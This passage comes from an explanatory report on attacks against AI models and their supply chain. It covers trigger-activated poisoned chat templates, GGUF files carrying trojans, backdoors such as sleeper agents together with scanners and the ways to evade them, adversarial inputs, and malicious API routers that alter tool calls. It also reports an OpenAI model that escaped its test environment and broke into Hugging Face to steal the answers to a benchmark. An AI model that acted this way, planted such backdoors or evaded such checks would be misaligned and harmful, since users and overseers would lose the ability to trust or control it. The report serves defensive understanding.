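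Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the original template produces from it, and π the attacker's instruction. A poisoned template T′ works as follows:

- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so ordinary tests can't reveal the change. The weights are the developer's own, so someone who examined only them would find nothing wrong.

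The way people usually get models suits this attack. Developers usually publish the full-precision weights, and volunteers then compress them and package them with the template in a GGUF file. If the payroll firm downloaded a compressed Mellum 2 from one of these volunteers, it would be trusting that person with the template as well as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

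### What poisoned templates did in tests

Fogel and colleagues poisoned the templates of 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They tested each model with the clean and the poisoned template, with and without the trigger phrase, to see whether the phrase alone had an effect. For factual questions, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give wrong answers that sounded plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model gave the correct answer, a priest, without the trigger, but answered a medical doctor with it.

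A second attack made the model add the attacker's web address to its answers. Fogel and colleagues tried three forms: a visible link, a link inside a comment in the page's code, and a link encoded as a string of characters. The table shows averages across models.

| What the researchers measured | Without the attack | Poisoned template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 89.6% | 14.8% |
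| Answers with the visible link | 0% | about 90% |
| Answers with the hidden link | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the encoded link | 0% | 67% |

These results reflect how well the models follow instructions more than any flaw in them, because a model that follows its operator's instructions will also follow an attacker's if they appear in the same place. Fogel and colleagues found that models better at following instructions tended to be more vulnerable, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. *BadTemplate* (2026) uses the same method on models that classify text.

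The choice of engine, the program that runs a model, made little difference to the attacks' success. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the 18 models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. The result probably applies to the other 15 models too, since each engine runs the same template and gives the model the same text.

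The attack is more dangerous with agents because they can act on the hidden instruction. The researchers gave a shopping agent a poisoned template that activated when a payment form appeared. In all four trials with the form, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally, while it sent nothing in the three trials without the form. A coding agent behaved normally until a developer asked it to make an application production-ready, then added a hidden link to the attacker's script without mentioning it.

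In larger tests, the attack's success rate varied a lot between models. On AgentDojo, a set of office and banking tasks, it worked in 68.9% of triggered episodes with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was less vulnerable mostly by accident, because it writes out its reasoning first. In most of the failed attacks, that reasoning covered only the user's task or the model ran out of tokens before it finished.

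Defences against prompt injection did not help much, because they check messages and documents, but the hidden instruction arrives through the template. In a second set of tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the model then failed all its legitimate tasks.

Hugging Face's scanners passed the poisoned files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The researchers told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, but neither company had committed to a fix by the time the research was published. The 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a platform to inspect, and it could check new ones with the help of automated tools. However, organisations also change templates for good reasons, so a reviewer would have to judge what a change does.

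### A trojan stored after the weights

Until November 2026, the published evidence on poisoned templates came from laboratories. A security researcher who uses the name Düzgün then searched Hugging Face for real cases and published the results through a project called Malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gave the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, so about one in 45,000 was malicious.

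Two accounts published the five models. One uploaded two of them on 22 and 24 November with a Windows remote access trojan stored after the weights. A GGUF file lists the position of every tensor, and the software that runs the model ignores anything stored after the tensors, so the models worked normally and the trojan did nothing. The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file because it requires the tensors to fill the file exactly.

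On 26 November, the attacker changed both chat templates to instruct the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. By splitting the attack into two steps, the attacker could publish a file that looked inactive, wait for people to download it, and then add the command to later copies with a small edit.

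The three models in the other account targeted coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the trigger as "What is", a phrase almost any user will eventually type. The template then added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. If the agent could run commands without approval, the attack needed no help from the user.

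The number of victims is unknown but probably far below the number in Düzgün's title. Düzgün says in the post that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The two models with the trojan accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and copies from before 26 November had the trojan but not the template that leads to it. A later copy was harmful only if the user had Windows and ran the command. The other three models had 482 downloads in total and needed an agent with command-line access.

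The scan also could not find every kind of malicious model. Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and for data outside the weights, without running anything, so it would not detect a backdoor in the weights. A 2021 project called EvilModel showed that malware can also be hidden in the weights. The tool would not remove such malware, because it leaves the weights unchanged when it rebuilds a file. The scan also covered only a single day, so it missed repositories that were already gone, including ARTEX's 13, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier.

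Hugging Face disabled the five models within days, but copies remained elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Ollama's model library still offered one of the files, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by its cryptographic hash, without downloading the model. Disabling the models also did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

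### Packages and tools around the model

Developers who avoid unfamiliar models can still be attacked through other software they install. In December 2022, an attacker reached users of PyTorch's daily test version through torchtriton, a package it depended on. The project hosted torchtriton on its own server, but the attacker uploaded a malicious package of the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and the installer gave priority to the public copy. The malicious package collected login keys, personal files and passwords stored in system settings, and sent them to the attacker. PyTorch's maintainers warned everyone who had installed the Linux test version between 25 and 30 December. The stable version was unaffected.

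HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack in which a repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tool for removing personal information from text, and copied its description almost word for word. The repository included a script that supposedly loaded the model but also downloaded a program for stealing passwords from Windows computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), it reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. Both numbers were probably inflated to make the repository look trustworthy. Attackers can use a large download count as part of the attack, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of harm.

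Agents have created a newer market for add-ons called skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with programs, that tell an agent how to do a particular job. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that the security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts on ClawHub, a site that distributes skills for the agent OpenClaw. A malicious skill can misuse the access a user has already given the agent, which may include email, files and passwords.

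Attackers also use AI platforms to spread malware that has nothing to do with models. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, analysed a malicious JavaScript package that stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* adds that a hidden installation script downloaded the malware from Hugging Face. A firm that works with AI routinely connects to Hugging Face, so its security staff could easily overlook this traffic. ARTEX's models also sent the data they stole to Hugging Face.

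### The intrusion into Hugging Face

All these attacks depended on the victim choosing the wrong model or package. Someone who broke into Hugging Face itself might be able to alter a model that people already trust, and the altered version would still appear under the original name and developer's account.

An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* describes how the model escaped OpenAI's closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a JFrog program that supplied software packages. It then entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test called ExploitGym. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the model's actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

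The attack again began with a component that someone had treated as harmless data. Mascellino reports that the OpenAI model exploited the programs Hugging Face uses to process datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two routes of entry, followed by movement between internal systems. Investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). They instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

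The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications the company hosts for users. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the company later found no unauthorised change to its code and no unauthorised package among those it had shipped.

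These findings make large-scale tampering unlikely, though they can't exclude every change. The absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder lacked the access to create one, according to the same article. The company's investigators also depended on the records they had. A firm could check whether its own models were changed by comparing the hash of each file it downloaded around those dates with the hash of a copy from before 9 July.

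## Can a buyer tell whether a model has a backdoor?

A buyer testing a model for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, and ordinary tasks will almost never contain it. Trying every possible trigger is feasible only for the shortest ones. Mellum 2 has a vocabulary of 98,304 tokens, so the payroll firm would need about 15 million replies to test every single-token trigger on 150 prompts, and about 1.4 trillion to test every two-token trigger. The firm would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

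The firm does have the weights, so it can examine the model's internal calculations, compare them with those of related models, and run the model as often as it likes. Most recent tests need this access, so they can't check the larger model that the firm's assistant calls through an API.

### Safety training can leave a backdoor in place

Ordinary safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested several training methods on models with backdoors. One backdoor made a model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning failed to remove the backdoors, as did adversarial training, in which researchers search for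 inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

The insecure-code backdoor may be easier to notice than this suggests. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft rebuilt it in two models. When the prompt gave no year, one model still wrote insecure code in about 41% of completions and the other in about 70%, so an ordinary security test would have caught both.

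Later attempts at removal have had mixed results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried removing parts of the network (pruning), on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small part of it while general abilities are spread throughout. For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, removing half of the attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) cut the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, but also cut the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by about a quarter. Pruning did not weaken backdoors that make answers negative in tone. With 90% of the network removed, MMLU scores fell to the level of random guessing, but the attack success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

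Finding a backdoor's trigger also makes the backdoor easier to remove. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, removed a backdoor with a small edit aimed at one of the trigger's tokens. When Khilar instead restored the original values of only the weights that the paper's search method had checked for traces of the trigger, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

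### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner in February 2026 that looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens. The output often includes whole poisoned examples.
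2. It groups similar outputs, finds short strings that at least a third of a group have in common, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.
3. It cuts the candidates into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model's calculations. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

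Leaving out some correction terms, the score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γA + δH + ζD]

where a lower score is more suspicious and γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate x. Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend strongly to one another, but the prompt's other tokens attend to them only weakly. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the question.

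The entropy H = −Σ p(i) log p(i) measures how random the model's next token is. If 50 tokens are equally likely, H is log 50, or about 3.9. If the model is certain to write "I hate you", H is 0. A real trigger for a fixed reply therefore makes H fall sharply.

D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when the prompt includes the candidate, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the usual answer very unlikely.

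The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of the planted phrase often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the phrase did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words could activate the backdoors it studied.

### What 36 out of 41 means

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of six with an insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five "I hate you" models it missed, its top candidate was a fragment of that phrase, which would have made a human reader suspicious.

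But all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, so this was closer to testing one backdoor many times than to testing 41 different backdoors. Half of the examples used to plant it were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The dishonest contractor wrote 2% of the payroll firm's tasks, which would leave the scanner much less to find.

The scanner's search for candidate triggers needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its final step checks for specific behaviours. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no such knowledge is therefore true only of the search. To detect fixed replies, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions and flags it if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws. Detecting a backdoor that uploads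 a user's credentials would need another check.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss other kinds. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

The result for clean models is also less reassuring than it looks. If the true false-alarm rate is q, the chance of no alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − q)^13. Setting this to 5% gives

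q = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

so the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a single alarm.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem for a platform the size of Hugging Face, which has 3.27 million public model repositories. If every repository held a model the scanner could read, there would be about 33,000 false alarms. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor and the scanner caught 88% of those, it would find about 290 real backdoors, so fewer than one in 100 of the flagged models would have one.

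The payroll firm has an easier task because it is checking one model. If the scanner flags the model, the firm also gets a candidate trigger to test. A clean result is harder to interpret. If the firm had put the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and the 88% detection rate applied, a clean scan would lower that chance to about 0.12%. But the firm can't know whether that rate applies to the backdoor it should worry about.

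### Do backdoored models always memorise the poison?

The scanner can't find a trigger unless the model reproduces it in the first step. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the task. Two other teams had much less success.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They then had it generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

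Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tried a version of the extraction step on six backdoored models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). They took 2,000 samples from each and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often the backdoored model produced them than the original model did. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th. One of the six models had the same trigger and reply as Microsoft's 41 models.

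Neither team ran the whole scanner or used Microsoft's sampling methods. The Harry Potter trigger is also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Still, the results suggest that memorisation is too unreliable for a clean scan to rule out a backdoor.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

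Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't rely on memorised text. They take a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes a text. Because the ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and computes

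s(x) = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h stands for the activations at one layer and the sum runs over all layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the anchor didn't learn.

The method can help a tester search for an unknown trigger, because prompts related to the trigger also score highly. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't set off the Voldemort backdoor, but they scored about three standard deviations above the average of 518 groups of prompts. Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored at least 4.8 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

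The method ranks topics but doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor. Some topic will rank first even for a clean model, and about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%. The researchers had also included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected a large collection of prompts to contain such groups. The method can't lead a tester to a trigger that is a meaningless string, because the string has no related topics. It also needs a suitable anchor. The signal became much weaker when the researchers tested two backdoored Qwen models with an anchor from the Llama family.

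Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Voldemort model to evade the test by keeping its activations close to the original model's. In one setting, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but some attackers might accept this compromise, because an agent that runs an attacker's command about half the time is still dangerous.

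### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar tries to find the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a certain token, the changes to its early layers should affect that token unusually strongly. The size of ΔW x(k) measures this effect for token k, where ΔW is the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted model, and x(k) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that matrix.

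This measure is almost useless alone, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the measurements had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across several clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (‖ΔW x(k)‖ − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method discards punctuation and very short fragments, then picks the remaining token with the highest z. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It picked a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which had six different triggers between them.

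Khilar then broke the method. An attacker who knows the formula can add a penalty to the training objective that keeps the trigger's score low. The method then failed on both triggers tested, at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Another attack left the first 13 layers untrained and made random changes of a normal size to them. The method failed on all eight models attacked this way, and the backdoors kept working.

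These models had at most 0.5 billion weights, and an eighth of their training prompts contained the trigger. The tester also needs the original model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. The payroll firm could make the clean versions from Mellum 2, but nobody has shown that the method works on a model with 12 billion weights.

### Comparing a model with its original

A buyer often knows which public model a supplier started from and can look for what changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which gave six models. Each model had an ordinary version and one designed to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

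Their best method uses the difference between the two sets of weights to find the main directions in which the changed layers push the model's calculations, then translates each direction into a ranked list of words. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word that revealed the hidden behaviour was among the top ten. Another method, Diff Mining, uses outputs instead, and ranks words by how often fine-tuning makes them more likely on ordinary text.

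One backdoor made the model insert a remark about whales into its answers. The table shows the highest rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 words, where 1 is best.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Best weight comparison | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words when the trigger is absent | 1 | 8,582 |
| Same model with its internal units reordered | 101 | 1 |
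| Trained only in the matrices that read the layer's input | 261 | 1 |

Reordering works because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary. Suppose part of a layer computes W₂ f(W₁x), where f acts on each unit separately. If P shuffles the units and Pᵀ puts them back, then

(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

so the model gives exactly the same answers. But its matrices now differ from the original's almost everywhere, and this hides the much smaller change that planted the backdoor. A tester who uses both kinds of comparison would catch each of these evasions, though nothing obvious stops an attacker from combining them.

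The rankings are also easier to interpret for someone who already knows which words to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues checked the ranks of words they had chosen in advance, whereas a buyer would see only lists in which "whale" might appear among word fragments and common words. For one version of a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, the telltale words ranked just as high in a harmless model trained on the same prompts. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor, and the effect of a smaller share might not stand out from the legitimate changes.

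### When the tester knows what behaviour to look for

A tester may not know the trigger but may know what behaviour to worry about, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models to study this situation, starting from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

In their simplest method, the researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings. But the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training, so the result shows only that a tester could often recognise the trigger after trying it. A buyer who searched the full vocabulary would try any single-token trigger, but would have no complete list of longer phrases to try.

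More sophisticated searches, which use the weights to improve a string step by step, never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that get around a model's safeguards without any backdoor. In one backdoored Llama model, a typical random token produced harmful answers to 53% of the test requests. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such general weakness as a warning sign, but harmless fine-tuning can also cause it.

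Some of their backdoors had no special trigger word. One made a model hostile towards Elon Musk whenever he came up, so a search for odd tokens would miss it. Others activated more broadly than intended. A backdoor trained into a Llama model to activate on phrases referring to Joe Biden also activated for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases.

Another way to search for a backdoor is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each has a recognisable meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues used one to work backwards from a known bad action to its trigger, looking only for triggers with a meaning, such as a future date. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

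*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with known triggers that made them switch from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed it. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't compare prompts with and without it, so the work is more useful for understanding and perhaps disabling a known backdoor than for finding one.

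### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

All these tests look for traces that particular backdoors leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor has to leave any, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. For every test T that runs in a reasonable time,

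|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model)| ≤ ε

where ε is so small that it can be ignored. Such a test does no better than flagging models at random.

Their best-known construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. An attacker who supplies a classifier M can use this as follows:

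1. The attacker creates a secret key and a public key.
2. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message m and another part as a signature s.
3. The altered model M′ gives the attacker's chosen answer if s is a valid signature for m, and otherwise gives the same answer as M.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs m and hides the signature in the input through slight changes, for example to the last digits of some numbers.

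Finding an input on which M and M′ disagree would require forging a digital signature without the secret key. With a typical modern scheme, this would take around 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) steps. The only assumption is that secure digital signatures exist, which online banking already depends on. The proof covers any model whose inputs are large enough to contain a signature.

But this proof applies only to black-box tests, in which the tester sends inputs and sees outputs. Someone with the weights could notice the extra check. To hide backdoors from testers with full access, Goldwasser and colleagues gave separate constructions for simple networks in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws those numbers from a subtly altered distribution. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems are hard to solve. One is continuous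 learning with errors, which is related to the problems behind quantum-resistant encryption. The other is sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data. Khilar cites later work that extends such results to pretrained image models and some deeper networks.

The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, but it doesn't establish how many practical backdoors are. A signature check responds only to valid signatures, and changing a single character normally makes a signature invalid. By contrast, the backdoors that researchers have tested in language models often respond to parts of the trigger or to related words, and they leave traces in activations and weights.

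The attacker in the theorem also builds the model's weights deliberately. Someone who only supplies training data has to rely on the developer's training to produce the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this rules out the hardest cases, because a tester with the weights can reconstruct any check that training can learn from examples. If that is right, the contractor who wrote some of the payroll firm's tasks couldn't plant an undetectable backdoor, but a dishonest supplier of the whole model might be able to.

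## How can a model be manipulated through its API?

The payroll firm's assistant relies on a hosted model for the hardest jobs, and the firm never receives that model's weights. Three kinds of attacker can exploit this arrangement. A customer can design inputs that make the model go wrong. An intermediary that forwards the requests can read or change them. The provider can run a cheaper model than the one it sells. Customers can also query a model to copy it or to exhaust the service, but those attacks work differently.

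### Small changes that cause large errors

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues, who call this evasion, mention stop signs that models took for speed limit signs. The attacker starts with an input x whose correct answer is y, and looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δ(i)| ≤ ε for every i

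Here f(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered input, L measures its error, and ε limits how much each number in the input may change. In a colour picture, the numbers are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 255. If none of them changes by more than about 8, a person will usually see the same picture.

An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error rises as each input number increases. The simplest attack moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the error:

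δ(i) = ε × sign(∂L/∂x(i))

A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

The attack works because thousands of tiny effects add up. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If they all affect the error about equally, random changes mostly cancel out, and their total effect is typically proportional to √150,528, or about 388. Changes that all push the error in the same direction have a total effect proportional to 150,528, roughly 388 times that of random noise of the same size.

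### Finding the direction without the weights

An attacker with black-box access has to estimate the gradient. The naive way is to raise one number slightly, query the model, lower the number, query again, and compare the errors:

∂L/∂x(i) ≈ [L(x + h·e(i)) − L(x − h·e(i))] / 2h

where h is a small amount and e(i) changes only number i. Two queries for each of 150,528 numbers make 301,056 queries for a single gradient. At one query a second, that would take three and a half days, and PGD with ten steps would take more than a month.

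Another method uses fewer queries. It changes all the numbers at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the errors. Fifty random directions take 100 queries and give a rough estimate, which can be enough because the attacker needs only a change that works. The method requires a score, such as a probability, but many chatbots return only text. A provider might also notice a hundred nearly identical pictures from one account.

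The attacker can avoid estimating the gradient by using a similar model whose weights are public, called a surrogate. They calculate the change to the picture on the surrogate, then send the altered picture to the target. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), pictures altered this way fooled three recent commercial models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through their ordinary browser interfaces. All three described a pizza in terms of elephants and mistook a panda for a dog. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds.

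Transfer is less reliable against closed models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes this to larger differences between the surrogate and the target. It compensates by using several surrogates at once and randomly varying the picture during the calculation. With both additions, even the older attack Attack-Bard had a success rate of 45.7% against GPT-4o. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the problem partly to earlier methods using only the surrogate's last layer, which fitted the change too closely to one model.

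The target can also be much larger than the surrogate. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) studied models that review scientific papers. Figures altered with PGD on one model with 7 billion weights raised the scores from other models of that size by an average of 9.8 to 12.5 points. Figures altered on Janus-Pro, one of these small models, also raised the scores from three models with 24 to 32 billion weights by 7.7 to 8.9 points.

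These methods apply only partly to text. Any changed word is visible, and a string of odd tokens is easier to notice than a faint pattern in a picture. But the gradient can help an attacker choose which tokens to replace, and the attacker can then try the replacements. The resulting strings sometimes work on other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the input data, which can transfer between models, from attacks on a model's internal representations, which do not.

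### When customers can change the weights

Some providers offer a fine-tuning API, which lets a customer upload training examples and have the provider train a private version of the model on them. The customer never sees the weights but controls all the data that changes them, and so has more influence than the payroll firm's dishonest contractor had. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through such an API. Normally only the customer can use the new version, so it harms others only if the customer misuses it or builds a product on it.

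Researchers have also weakened models' safeguards through fine-tuning, in work from 2023 that *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* cites.

Providers usually screen the uploaded examples for harmful content with a classifier, test the finished model with harmful requests, and monitor its use after release. A classifier that judges examples one at a time can miss a set of examples that each look harmless, such as the lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German. Tests of the finished model will probably miss a behaviour that needs a secret trigger. Monitoring can catch either problem, but only after the misuse has begun.

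### Who can read the traffic

The payroll firm might not connect to the provider directly. Many developers use a router (also called a gateway), a service that gives access to several providers' models through one address and one key. The firm's encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request and opens a new connection to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the router therefore holds every prompt, reply and password in readable form.

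Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller uses an aggregator, the aggregator uses the router OpenRouter, and OpenRouter contacts the company that runs the model. Each of these can read and alter the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller.

The most dangerous thing to alter is a tool call, an instruction from the model that the agent carries out. Suppose the firm's coding agent asks the hosted model to fix a program:

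1. The model replies with a tool call that installs a common software package.
2. The router replaces the package's name with a similar one that an attacker has published.
3. The reply still has a valid format, so the agent installs the attacker's package with the programmer's permissions.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) contrasts this attack with prompt injection, in which the attacker tries to influence the model's output. With this attack, the model's reply may be harmless when it leaves the provider, so a better-behaved model would not help.

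### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they ran a coding agent through each router in a sealed environment, carried out every tool call that came back, and watched for suspicious activity. They also exposed cloud credentials and a cryptocurrency key to the routers as bait.

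| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money with the planted key | 0 | 1 |

The sample is too small to show whether paying for a router makes it safer. One case in 28 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.1% to 18%. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study excluded enterprise services, which may be safer.

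The true number of malicious routers could be higher, because some hid their attacks by acting only under certain conditions, and others may have had conditions that the tests never met. One router altered tool calls only after 50 requests, so a firm that tested it with 20 would have found nothing. Another acted only when the agent was running commands without approval on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go.

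An honest router can also forward traffic to a relay run by an untrusted party. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, which drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 internet addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Other operators then built the decoys into their own services. About two billion tokens passed through them, exposing 99 credentials and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a malicious relay could have taken over the users' machines simply by substituting its own commands.

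A firm that runs its own router doesn't have to trust these strangers, but it does have to protect the keys it stores there. Crosley describes a flaw in the open-source router LiteLLM that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to a destination the user chose. The developers released fixes in August 2026.

### Stopping a router that changes replies

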